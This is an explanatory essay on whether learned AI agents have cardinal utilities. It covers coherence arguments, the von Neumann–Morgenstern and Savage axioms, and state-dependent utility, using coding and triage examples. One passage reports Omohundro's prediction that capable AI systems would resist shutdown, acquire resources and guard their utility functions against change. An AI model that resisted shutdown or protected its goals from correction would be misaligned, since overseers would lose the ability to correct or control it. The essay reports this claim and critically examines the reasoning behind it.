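# Do learned AI agents have the cardinal utilities that coherence arguments need?

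## Coherence arguments and cardinal utility

Coherence arguments hold that an agent whose preferences do not fit the rule "maximise expected utility" will accept choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and that a sufficiently capable agent will therefore behave as though it followed the rule. Since 2007, writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict the behaviour of AI systems far more capable than those of their day. Expected utility is the average value to the agent of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This average makes sense only if the values have a scale, which shows how much better one outcome is than another as well as which is better.

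It is unclear whether trained systems have cardinal utilities. Suppose an AI model works on a coding task and then a medical task. In the coding task, it consistently prefers a patch that passes every test to one that passes most of them, and prefers either to a patch that breaks the build. In the medical task, it prefers a correct diagnosis to a referral, and a referral to a wrong diagnosis. Both rankings are consistent. But the model's behavior doesn't show how the improvement from a partial pass to a full pass compares with the improvement from a referral to a correct diagnosis, because the model never has to give up one for the other. It may have a single scale that measures both improvements, a separate scale for each task, or only the two rankings.

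The model in this example is a *learned agent*, meaning that its choices come from training rather than from a utility function its designers wrote in. A *context* is the situation, prompt or task in which the agent makes a choice, as distinct from the options it chooses between. The coding task and the medical task are two contexts. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each context a choice, or a probability distribution over choices. Training shapes the policy, but that doesn't settle whether the policy amounts to pursuing something with a definite scale.

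Steve Omohundro described an early version of the problem in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He observed that a chess machine whose owners also want it to play checkers needs some way to weigh one game against the other. His solution, taken from economics, was to give every outcome a number that describes its desirability.

### Rankings and scales

An *ordinal* utility function gives only the order of preference, as finishing places give only the order of the runners in a race. In a *cardinal* utility function, the differences between the numbers can also be compared, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The usual comparison is with temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units (F = 1.8·C + 32), but on both scales the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C (10 degrees in Celsius, 18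 in Fahrenheit). However, 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because the ratio depends on the scale, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

A ranking of outcomes is enough for choosing between sure things, but generally not for choosing between gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Suppose an agent ranks four outcomes, with ordinal utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5 from worst to best. One gamble offers an even chance of the outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of those numbered 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. But the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 10 express the same ranking, and with them the averages are 3 and 5, which favours the second. A ranking does settle some choices between gambles, such as an even chance of the two best outcomes against an even chance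 of the two worst, but it cannot settle a choice in which the agent must risk something bad for the chance of something good. Most practical decisions are of that kind.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain a cardinal scale from preferences alone, provided that the agent has preferences between lotteries as well as between sure outcomes. A lottery here is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, A ≽ B when it either prefers A or is indifferent, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the four axioms in this form:

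- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: for all A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will risk the worst outcome for a good enough chance of the best, and will keep the middle one if the risk is too high.
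- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not reverse the preference.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Here EU(L) = Σ pᵢ·u(oᵢ) is the expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ. By the same theorem, another function v represents the same preferences in this way if and only if v = a·u + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. The utility is cardinal because only its unit and zero point can be chosen freely, as with temperature.

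The argument for cardinal utility relies heavily on the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais made such pairs of preferences famous. The second pair of options is the first pair with a coin toss deciding whether the person gets the chosen option or nothing, so independence rules out holding both preferences. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $5 million has a utility of 1, the first preference requires $1 million to have a utility above 0.9, and the second requires it to have a utility below 0.9.

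Cardinal utilities can be measured by finding a point of indifference, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the lottery has expected utility 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok must also have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Squaring the original utilities would keep the order but put Bangkok at 9/16 while the lottery stayed at 3/4, which would wrongly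 imply that she prefers the lottery.

The utility scale covers only the outcomes that were compared to construct it. Running the same procedure on the AI model in the coding task and again in the medical task would produce two cardinal scales, each with its own zero and unit. The encyclopedia entry describes the same problem in comparing two people. Two travellers may have the same preferences over every destination and every lottery, although one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least, and one cannot tell this from their choices. To join the model's two scales, one needs its preferences between options that involve both tasks, such as whether it prefers a certain referral to an even chance of a broken build or a correct diagnosis. To apply completeness to all outcomes is to assume that the agent has those preferences. Without them, one could multiply every medical utility by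 ten (a context-dependent rescaling) without contradicting any of its choices.

### The argument, premise by premise

The theorem is conditional: it describes agents that satisfy the axioms and gives no reason to expect that any particular agent will. Coherence arguments try to supply the reason. In Bales's reconstruction the steps are these:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
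2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses, because a great deal of effort will go into making them competent, and accepting sure losses is a failure of competence.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, will behave as if they maximised expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps people to predict what the systems will do.

The standard support for step 1 is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A waiter is about to hand her a slice of mushroom, and she pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the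 onion for mushroom, both for free, and she accepts each time. She now has the slice she began with and one penny less. She followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that an available alternative, refusing every trade, was better in one respect she cares about and worse in none.

This money-pump argument supports transitivity by ruling out cyclic preferences, but an agent can avoid the pump with any consistent ranking of the three toppings, so ordinal utilities are enough. The argument gives no reason to think that the diner likes onion twice as much as pineapple, or that there is a fact about whether the diner does.

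Yudkowsky gets from preference orderings to quantities by considering goods that the agent can trade in varying amounts. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She finishes with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with. When she bought, she acted as if an orange were worth at least 4 apples, and when she first sold one, as if it were worth at most 2. She can avoid losses like this only if her trades fit some consistent *exchange rate*, the amount of one good she will give up for a unit of another. Once all goods have consistent rates, one can express their values in a common unit and call it utility.

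He extends the idea to gambles, using the Allais preferences. An agent with these preferences will pay a penny to set a switch to the $5 million gamble before a coin toss, and another penny to set it back once the coin has come up in its favour. He offers these cases as intuitive reasons to think that a theorem ought to exist, and notes in a footnote that none of them is a proof. All of them also involve goods that pass through the same hands in a single series of trades, which the coding and medical tasks lack. Bales finds no money pump for continuity in the existing literature.

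### Where the argument came from

Omohundro presented the argument to an AI audience in September 2007, in a talk preserved as Omohundro (2007), *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. Economists' proofs had started from axioms that an agent had to accept to count as rational. Omohundro conceded that it is hard to show that an AI system with a complicated origin will obey such axioms, and thought it a much stronger argument that violating them wastes resources. He called violations "vulnerabilities", ways of using up space, time, matter or energy with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. A month later, in Omohundro (2007), *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, he presented the theorem itself as showing that an agent that does not behave as an expected-utility maximiser is open to losing resources for no benefit. This goes beyond what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, since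 their theorem is about representing preferences with a utility function and does not involve losses.

Omohundro thought machines would remove their vulnerabilities because they could improve themselves. Evolution corrects only the mistakes that creatures make in situations they encounter. He recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for a month, because too few of its ancestors had encountered bumpers. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code would look for every possible vulnerability, including those nobody had yet exploited, and would end up as the rational agent described in economics textbooks.

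From this, he expected nearly all such systems to have four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition, and creativity. He reasoned that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. On this view, even a chess machine would resist being turned off and would guard its utility function against change. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found these arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to model them formally.

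The efficiency drive most clearly depends on a common scale for comparing gains. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a rational system divides memory, time or computing power among its parts until a little more of the resource would add the same expected utility whichever part received it. An agent that splits an hour of computing between debugging and diagnosis can follow this principle only if a gain in debugging is worth a definite amount of gain in diagnosis.

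Current AI systems get their dispositions mainly from training, so Bales bases step 2 on the pressures of development: human work, selection among competing systems, and the use of AI to improve AI. He doubts that these pressures are enough. A flaw does an agent no harm if nobody can exploit it, and an adversary can usually lie to the agent instead. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they still do so in ruthless markets. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions that must hold before the risk of loss from inconsistent preferences changes an agent: the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of it must motivate the agent, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. These objections still leave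 some pressure towards coherence, but its strength is unknown.

The pressure towards coherence is also uneven for learned agents. Developers apply it in the training environment, so, as Bales remarks in a footnote, one might expect a system to approximate an expected-utility maximiser in similar environments. If so, the argument best supports expecting consistency within a familiar task. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting a stable rate of trade-off between two tasks that the system never had to weigh against each other in training.

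### Having a utility function and behaving as if one had it

The claim that an agent maximises expected utility can mean two things. The stronger claim is that the agent contains a utility function, computes expected utilities from it and acts on the result. The weaker claim is that the agent behaves as if it did this, whatever happens inside it. Omohundro (2008) predicted that the stronger claim would hold, writing that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Bales discusses only the weaker claim, because it does not matter for prediction which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a corresponding choice in the theory, where one can start from utilities and probabilities and derive what the agent should prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities. The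 von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from preferences, so on its own it establishes nothing about an agent's internal workings.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which such a derived number may not correspond to anything in the agent's mind. Robert, a hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between. His behaviour fits a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well. He may find the thought of pricing a life repugnant and have no figure in mind. The weaker claim also creates a problem for step 4 of the argument because, as Bales notes, any behaviour maximises some expected utility unless one limits which utilities can be ascribed to the agent.

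The two claims have different implications for the model with a coding task and a medical task. If training had produced an internal utility function that covered the outcomes of both tasks, there would be a fact about how a full pass on the tests compares with a correct diagnosis, even if the model never had to choose between them. A researcher might hope to find that fact by examining the model's internals. If the utility function only summarises the model's choices, its scale is determined only as far as those choices determine it. Robert's options narrowed his price to a range of $100,000, but if the model never faces a choice between the two tasks, nothing bounds the exchange rate between them.

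## When utility is fixed only within each context

How tightly an agent's preferences fix its utilities depends on what the agent compares. It may compare the outcomes of a single task, gambles over those outcomes, or whole policies, which cover every task at once. Economists say that observations *identify* a quantity when they are consistent with only one value of it.

Suppose again that the model has a coding task and a medical task. The medical task is triage, in which the model either diagnoses a patient or refers them to a doctor. Write u(x, o) for the utility of outcome o in context x. In coding, let a broken build, a partial pass and a full pass have utilities 0, 2 and 3. In triage, let a wrong diagnosis, a referral and a correct diagnosis have utilities 0, 1 and 4.

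### Choices within a context

An observer who knows only how the model ranks outcomes within each context can replace u(x, o) with fₓ(u(x, o)), where fₓ is any strictly increasing function and can differ between contexts. The coding utilities could equally be 0, 2 and 1,000.

If the observer also knows the model's preferences between gambles within each context, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to each context separately. The observer can then replace u(x, o) only with a(x)·u(x, o) + b(x), where a(x) is positive. This still allows the observer to multiply the coding utilities by 5, giving 0, 10 and 15, and leave the triage utilities unchanged. Testing more gambles over coding outcomes would measure the coding utilities more precisely but would not relate their scale to the triage scale.

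Choice frequencies put coding and triage on one utility scale only if the model is equally sensitive to utility differences in both, and this can't be determined from the frequencies. If the model picks the better patch 99% of the time and the better medical response 70% of the time, the difference between the patches may matter more to it, or it may be more sensitive to utility differences when coding. A common statistical model of choice makes the log-odds of choosing r over s equal to α(ηᵣ − ηₛ), where ηᵣ and ηₛ are the options' expected utilities and α is the chooser's sensitivity to differences in utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies this kind of model to language models, includes a proof that multiplying every utility by *a* has the same effect on choices as multiplying α by *a*. For example, odds of nine to one have a logarithm of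 about 2.2, which fits a utility difference of 2.2 with a sensitivity of 1, or a difference of 0.22 with a sensitivity of 10. The paper removes the ambiguity by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which it describes as a convention.

### Preferences over whole policies

A choice between policies can require weighing the two contexts against each other, because one policy may be better at coding and the other at triage. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, a study of training language models on human feedback, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) work out how far such choices identify utility. They treat a language model as a policy π that gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and they assume someone has preferences over all such policies. Mixing two policies equally means averaging their response probabilities in every context.

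If these preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, there is a function r such that one policy is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as high a value of

V(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x)·r(x, y).

The value of a policy is therefore the sum, over contexts, of the expected value of its responses in each context. A second function r′ represents the same preferences if and only if r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), where a > 0. The factor a no longer depends on the context, so doubling the value of a coding improvement requires doubling the value of a triage improvement too.

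The difference this makes shows in a comparison of two policies.

| | Coding | Triage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | full pass: 3 | referral: 1 | 4 |
| Policy 2 | partial pass: 2 | correct diagnosis: 4 | 6 |
| Policy 1 minus policy 2 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| The same, with coding utilities multiplied by 5 | +5 | −3 | +2 |

Multiplying the coding utilities by 5 changes no preference within coding or within triage, including preferences between gambles, but it reverses the ranking of the two policies. The policies are equally good at a multiplier of 3, so someone who prefers policy 2 must use a multiplier below 3. Preferences between mixtures of policies determine the multiplier exactly. For a policy that gives a partial pass in coding and a referral in triage, the original numbers make raising the partial pass to a full pass worth as much as a 1/3 chance of raising the referral to a correct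 diagnosis. With the coding utilities multiplied by 5, a 3/5 chance of the coding improvement is worth as much as the triage improvement for certain.

The shifts b(x) remain free because every policy has to respond in every context. Adding 100 to the value of every coding response adds 100 to the value of every policy, which leaves their order unchanged. Preferences over policies therefore show how much triage quality a gain in coding is worth, but not whether it is better to receive a coding prompt or a triage prompt. Identifying that would require preferences between gambles that determine the context as well as the response. The table below lists what each kind of preference leaves free.

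| Preferences between | Permitted changes to the utilities | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within each context | any increasing function, one for each context | the sizes of differences, even within a context |
| Gambles within each context | a(x)·u + b(x) | trade-offs between contexts |
| Whole policies | a·r + b(x) | which context is better to be in |
| Gambles over contexts and outcomes together | a·u + b | only the unit and the zero |

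Whitfill and Slocum prefer to read the preferences over policies as the developer's, but coherence arguments need preferences that belong to the agent. A developer chooses between versions of a model, while a deployed model usually chooses only a response to a given prompt, so its ordinary behaviour provides the evidence in the first two rows of the table. The difference between ranking responses and ranking policies also matters to developers, because Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can reliably find the policy a developer likes best from rankings of responses within each prompt.

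The missing scale between contexts also has no effect when the agent can do its best in all of them at once. A model that can produce both a full pass and a correct diagnosis will do so whatever the multiplier, since that policy is best in each context. The scale affects the best policy only when the agent must trade one context off against another, for example because computing time or the amount the model can learn is limited. The behavior of a very capable agent with plenty of resources might therefore reveal little about how it weighs one task against another.

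### Why the values add up

Whitfill and Slocum obtain the sum from a result that economists had already proved for a problem of the same form. In the theory of choice under uncertainty, an *act* assigns a lottery over outcomes to each possible state of the world. A language model assigns a distribution over responses to each prompt, so it is an act if prompts are treated as states and responses as outcomes. The four axioms therefore hold exactly when a sum of this kind represents the preferences, by a proposition in David Kreps's *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988).

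An example with two contexts, coding and triage, shows why the values add. The axioms guarantee a function V on policies that assigns an even mixture of two policies the average of their values. Let π₀ be any reference policy. Let π_C be the policy that follows π in coding and π₀ in triage, and let π_T follow π in triage and π₀ in coding. An even mixture of π_C and π_T is the same policy as an even mixture of π and π₀, because in each context both mixtures follow π half the time and π₀ half the time. The two mixtures therefore have the same value, so V(π) = V(π_C) + V(π_T) − V(π₀). The first term depends only on what π does in coding, the second depends only on what it does in triage, and the third is constant. Each of the first two terms is also linear in the response probabilities, so it is an expected value.

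Whitfill and Slocum prove the uniqueness result themselves:

1. Suppose r and r′ both represent the preferences, and call the resulting policy values V and V′. Both put the policies in the same order, so V′ = f(V) for some strictly increasing function f.
2. Both values are averages under mixing, so f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t) for all values s and t that V takes and every λ between 0 and 1. Only a straight line has this property, which gives V′ = a·V + b with a positive.
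3. The sum of π(y|x)·[r′(x, y) − a·r(x, y)] over all contexts and responses therefore equals b for every policy. Now vary the response in one context and hold the others fixed. Because the sum does not change, r′(x, y) − a·r(x, y) must be the same for every response in that context. Call this number b(x).

A separate factor for each context would fail at step 2, since changing the balance between contexts changes the order of some policies.

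The result depends on independence, which is a stronger requirement than it may seem when applied to policies. Suppose a developer wants a model to treat two equally qualified loan applicants alike, and cares more about this than about whether the model approves or rejects them. The developer prefers approving both to approving only the second, and rejecting both to approving only the first. Independence then requires the developer to prefer an even mixture of the two equal-treatment policies to an even mixture of the two unequal ones. But the two mixtures are the same policy, because both approve each applicant half the time. The developer's preferences therefore violate independence, and no sum over contexts can represent them.

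Within-prompt preferences also depend on this separability. Whitfill and Slocum define one response as at least as good as another for a given prompt if switching to it makes no policy worse, whatever the policy does on other prompts. In the loan example, neither response is at least as good as the other in this sense, because the better answer to one applicant depends on the answer to the other. Preferences over policies that satisfy the axioms always determine preferences within each context, but preferences within each context don't always determine preferences over policies, as the multiplier of 5 showed.

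### State-dependent utility

Karni and Schmeidler (1980) state the uniqueness result for acts in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* and credit it to a 1970 book by Peter Fishburn. They were working on a puzzle about belief. Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 how to derive a person's utilities, and the probabilities they assign to states, from their choices between acts. His derivation treats an outcome as equally valuable in every state. That assumption is doubtful for insurance on life, health or heirlooms, where the value of money may depend on what has happened.

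If utility can depend on the state, a person's choices don't determine their probabilities and utilities separately. Suppose the person assigns probability p(s) to state s and utility u(s, o) to outcome o in that state. For each state, we can multiply p(s) by any positive number k(s) and divide u(s, o) by k(s) without changing their product. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total corrects this and rescales every expected utility by the same factor, so the new probabilities and utilities imply the same choices.

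Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, illustrates this with a two-currency example that goes back to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a woman is indifferent between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, she must think rain and dry weather equally likely. Now suppose a dollar buys one euro if it rains and half a euro if it stays dry. If a euro, rather than a dollar, is worth the same to her in either case, then $100 is worth half as much to her in dry weather as in rain, and she must think dry weather twice as likely as rain. Her bets therefore fit a 1/2 probability of rain and a 1/3 probability equally well.

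The function r(x, y) in the theorem about policies is a product of this kind. A coding improvement may count for a lot because the person comparing policies cares about code, or because they expect many coding prompts. Karni and Schmeidler call such a function an "evaluation function" rather than a utility function because it implicitly includes a probability.

The product of probability and utility difference is enough to rank policies at given context frequencies, but how it divides into those two factors matters when the frequencies change. In the original example, policy 1 gains 1 in coding and loses 3 in triage. One description of the chooser gives the two contexts equal probabilities, with utility differences of 2 and 6. Another gives coding a probability of 1/4 and triage 3/4, with utility differences of 4 and 4. Both give products of 1 and 3. Suppose a deployment plan sets the share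 of coding prompts at 70%. Under the first description, policy 1 gains 1.4 and loses 1.8, so policy 2 is still better. Under the second, policy 1 gains 2.8 and loses 1.2, so policy 1 is better.

Ordinary learning does not reveal which description is right. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, note that two such descriptions still imply the same preferences after both are updated by Bayes' rule on the same observed event. They imply different preferences only when something sets the new probabilities independently of the old ones, as the deployment plan does.

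### What it takes to separate belief from scale

The usual remedy is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. Baccelli quotes Karni as describing this assumption as a convention that the axioms do not imply. Savage's axioms exclude some forms of state-dependence, but they allow the rescaling above because it changes no choices. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, the assumption is implausible for prompts, since the answer "Yes" would have to be equally valuable after every question.

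Karni and Schmeidler's 1980 solution is to ask for more preferences. Suppose a football fan must decide whether to go to the stadium or watch the game at home, and it may rain. In an ordinary choice, the fan compares the two options given the chance of rain he expects. Karni and Schmeidler also ask him to compare outcomes in different states, such as sitting in the stadium in the rain and sitting at home while the sun shines. A consistency axiom ties these comparisons to his ordinary choices. Together they identify his probabilities, provided that in every state he prefers some outcomes to others, and put his utilities on a single scale. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine the fan actually facing such a choice, but they think such comparisons are conceivable. For instance, someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land is choosing between different probabilities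 of the same states.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, instead use preferences under a single hypothetical probability distribution. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* objects that the choice of this distribution is arbitrary, so the method, unlike the earlier one, does not guarantee a unique answer.

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for evidence in people's actual choices. A sailor about to cross the Atlantic may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. His bets on these three states identify only products of probability and utility. But he can take on a volunteer crew, which makes a broken mast less likely relative to minor damage. Suppose that swapping one bet for another is worth the same to him with or without the crew. The crew shifts probability from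 a broken mast to minor damage without changing the value of the swap, so the swap must add the same utility in both states, which puts them on a common scale. The crew cannot affect the weather, so adding the no-storm state to that scale requires new information, such as tomorrow's forecast.

The method requires that the sailor's action change the probabilities of the outcomes but not their values. Even then, Drèze expects that the full conditions for separating probability from utility will often not be met. A learned agent could meet similar conditions if it had some control over which tasks it received, for example by choosing which requests to accept from a queue. An agent that answers each prompt as it arrives has no such control.

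Baccelli shows that some agents' choices reveal their probabilities even when the agents have no influence over the state, again assuming that utility does not shift with the act chosen. None of these agents maximises expected utility. One of them uses a set of probability distributions and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. Under the same assumption, the beliefs of an expected-utility maximiser without influence over the state cannot be identified from its choices. So the agent that coherence arguments predict is the one whose choices reveal least about the division between probability and utility.

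A last option is to fix the scale by convention, giving the worst outcome in each context a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. In the example, policy 1 then gains 1/3 in coding and loses 3/4 in triage, so policy 2 ranks higher. But suppose triage has one more possible outcome, the death of a patient, at −96 on the original scale. The range in triage is now 100, the loss shrinks to 3/100, and policy 1 ranks higher. Triage counts for less because the possible outcomes now include a death that neither policy causes. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) propose a different rule, on which the first dollar gained has the same value in every state. They need such a rule to state standard results about investment, but they warn that the resulting probabilities may not represent anyone's beliefs. The probabilities can also change with the person's wealth.

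### Rescaling and changed exchange rates

Context-dependent rescaling differs from a change in the agent's preferences, though the two are easy to confuse. Multiplying all the utilities in a context by a(x) multiplies every difference between them by the same amount, so ratios of differences and exchange rates within the context stay the same. Suppose a model will accept one extra bug to save an hour of work when it writes a prototype. It will accept the same trade after any rescaling of the prototype context. But if it requires a saving of fifty hours per bug when it writes software for a pacemaker, no choice of a(x) and b(x) turns one set of utilities into the other, so the model has a different utility function over bugs and hours in each context.

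Karni and Schmeidler make the same distinction in their 1991 paper, reserving the term "state-dependent preferences" for cases in which the utilities in one state are not a positive linear transformation of those in another. Their example is a person buying life insurance who is neutral towards financial risk while alive but averse to it on behalf of heirs. Suppose utility equals wealth in the first case and the square root of wealth in the second. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $50 while the person is alive but $25 after death, because half of √100 is 5 and 5 squared is 25. Rescaling utility could not produce this difference, because it doesn't change the sure amount that is valued equally with a gamble.

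When the same goods appear in two contexts, an observer can detect a change in their exchange rate from the choices made within each context. Those choices cannot reveal a pure rescaling of utility, which limits what experiments on AI models can show about a common scale. Suppose researchers find the same exchange rate between bugs and hours under a hundred different prompts. This shows that the model's utilities for those goods agree up to rescaling, but the stakes in one prompt may still count for a thousand times the stakes in another when the two compete. If the rate instead varies from prompt to prompt, the model lacks a single utility function over bugs and hours, even up to rescaling. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a test of whether exchange rates that researchers fit to a model's choices shift between deployment contexts.

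A good that appears in both contexts can link their scales, but only with an added assumption. If we assume that an hour of work has the same utility in prototyping and in pacemaker software, we can express the value of a bug in each context in a common unit. But the comparison depends on which good we hold constant. If we assume instead that a bug has the same utility in both, an hour is worth fifty times as much in the prototype as in the pacemaker software. Neither assumption is necessary if the model can move an hour from one project to the other, because its decision then reveals a trade-off between the two.

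### An unknown scale or no scale

Suppose nobody has observed the agent make a choice that involves both coding and triage. Its utilities in the two contexts might still have a relative scale that observers haven't discovered, or they might have none.

Some economists treat the scale as real. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) defines an "actual" utility function, which can be recovered once a person's actual beliefs are identified. This function makes it meaningful to say that a dollar is twice as valuable in one state as in another. On this view, the woman who bets on the weather does believe that rain has a particular probability, but we can't infer it from her bets alone. A learned agent might similarly have an internal quantity that weighs coding against triage, or a settled disposition to choose one over the other if they ever competed.

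On the opposite view, utilities and probabilities only summarise choices, so when two summaries fit equally well, neither is more correct. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) mentions, without endorsing, a version of this position on which beliefs have meaning only within a model that separates them from utilities. Baccelli quotes Robert Nau's view that a true probability makes sense only as a primitive that people disclose in unsubstantiated verbal reports. He also quotes Drèze's remark that one can define the probability of an event precisely only when the decision-maker chooses it. If this view holds for a learned agent, the multiplier between coding and triage is a product of the notation, and there is no fact about which improvement is larger, just as there is none about whether ten degrees is more than ten metres.

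The second reading has more force for learned agents than for people. People constantly make choices across contexts because they have to divide limited time and money among many concerns. A model may never have had to choose between a patch and a diagnosis during training. Asking it to choose creates a new context, because the question is itself a prompt. The answer shows how the model behaves in that context, but doesn't necessarily reflect a weighting it already had.

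Some patterns of answers would still favour one reading over the other. If the model has a common scale, its exchange rates should be consistent. Suppose it treats one triage improvement as worth three coding improvements, and one coding improvement as worth two translation improvements. It should then treat one triage improvement as worth six translation improvements, however the question is worded, and should divide limited computing time accordingly. Rates that change with the wording, or that don't multiply like this, would suggest that the model produces new rates each time it is asked.

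The two readings also have different consequences for the coherence argument. If the scale exists but is unknown, the agent can satisfy completeness over policies, and the theorem can describe it even though nobody can yet predict how it would trade coding against triage. If there is no scale, completeness fails. An agent's preferences might settle only that the multiplier on coding is between 1 and 10, so that it prefers one policy to another only if that policy is better at every multiplier in that range. Policy 1 beats policy 2 when the multiplier is above 3 and loses when it is below 3, so the agent has no preference between them. Philosophers call this a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, which a slight improvement to either policy would break. If policy 1 improves by 0.1 in triage, the break-even multiplier falls only from 3 to 2.9, and the agent still has no preference.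 Such an agent can satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom within coding and within triage, and still have no single utility function that ranks its policies.

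## What each theorem assumes about cardinal value

Writers on coherence cite several results besides von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, including Savage's theorem, the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem. Some of these results derive a cardinal scale from preferences, while others assume one because they start from sums of money or numerical losses.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: the scale as a result

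The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern only which lotteries the agent prefers, and mention no amounts of value. They still yield a cardinal scale. For the coding outcomes, with a full pass as the best and a broken build as the worst, the construction runs as follows:

1. By independence, a lottery between a full pass and a broken build gets better as the chance of a full pass rises.
2. By completeness and continuity, at exactly one chance the agent is indifferent between this lottery and a certain partial pass. Call that chance the utility of a partial pass. With the earlier utilities of 0, 2 and 3, it is 2/3.
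3. By independence again, the agent does not mind if the equivalent lottery replaces a partial pass inside a larger lottery. An even chance of a partial pass or a broken build is therefore as good as a 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3 chance of a full pass.
4. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of a full pass, and that chance is its expected utility. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher one.

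Step 2 fails for an agent that gives one outcome absolute priority. If a model would never risk a patient's death for any other gain, however small the risk, no real number is low enough to be the utility of a death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people think they would refuse any gamble between death and $10, yet would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

The theorem assumes that the agent can compare every probability mixture of the outcomes, but it does not assume a cardinal scale. Using it to compare outcomes from different contexts therefore assumes that the agent can already compare across those contexts.

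### Savage: the same value in every state

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from preferences between acts. Four of his six axioms require a complete and transitive ordering, separability between states (the "sure-thing principle"), at least one strict preference, and events that divide into parts as improbable as one likes. The other two concern the value of outcomes in different states:

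- P3, or state neutrality: if the agent prefers outcome X to outcome Y for certain, it also prefers X to Y given any event that it does not rule out.
- P4: if the agent would rather stake one prize on event E than on event F, it would rather stake any other prize on E too.

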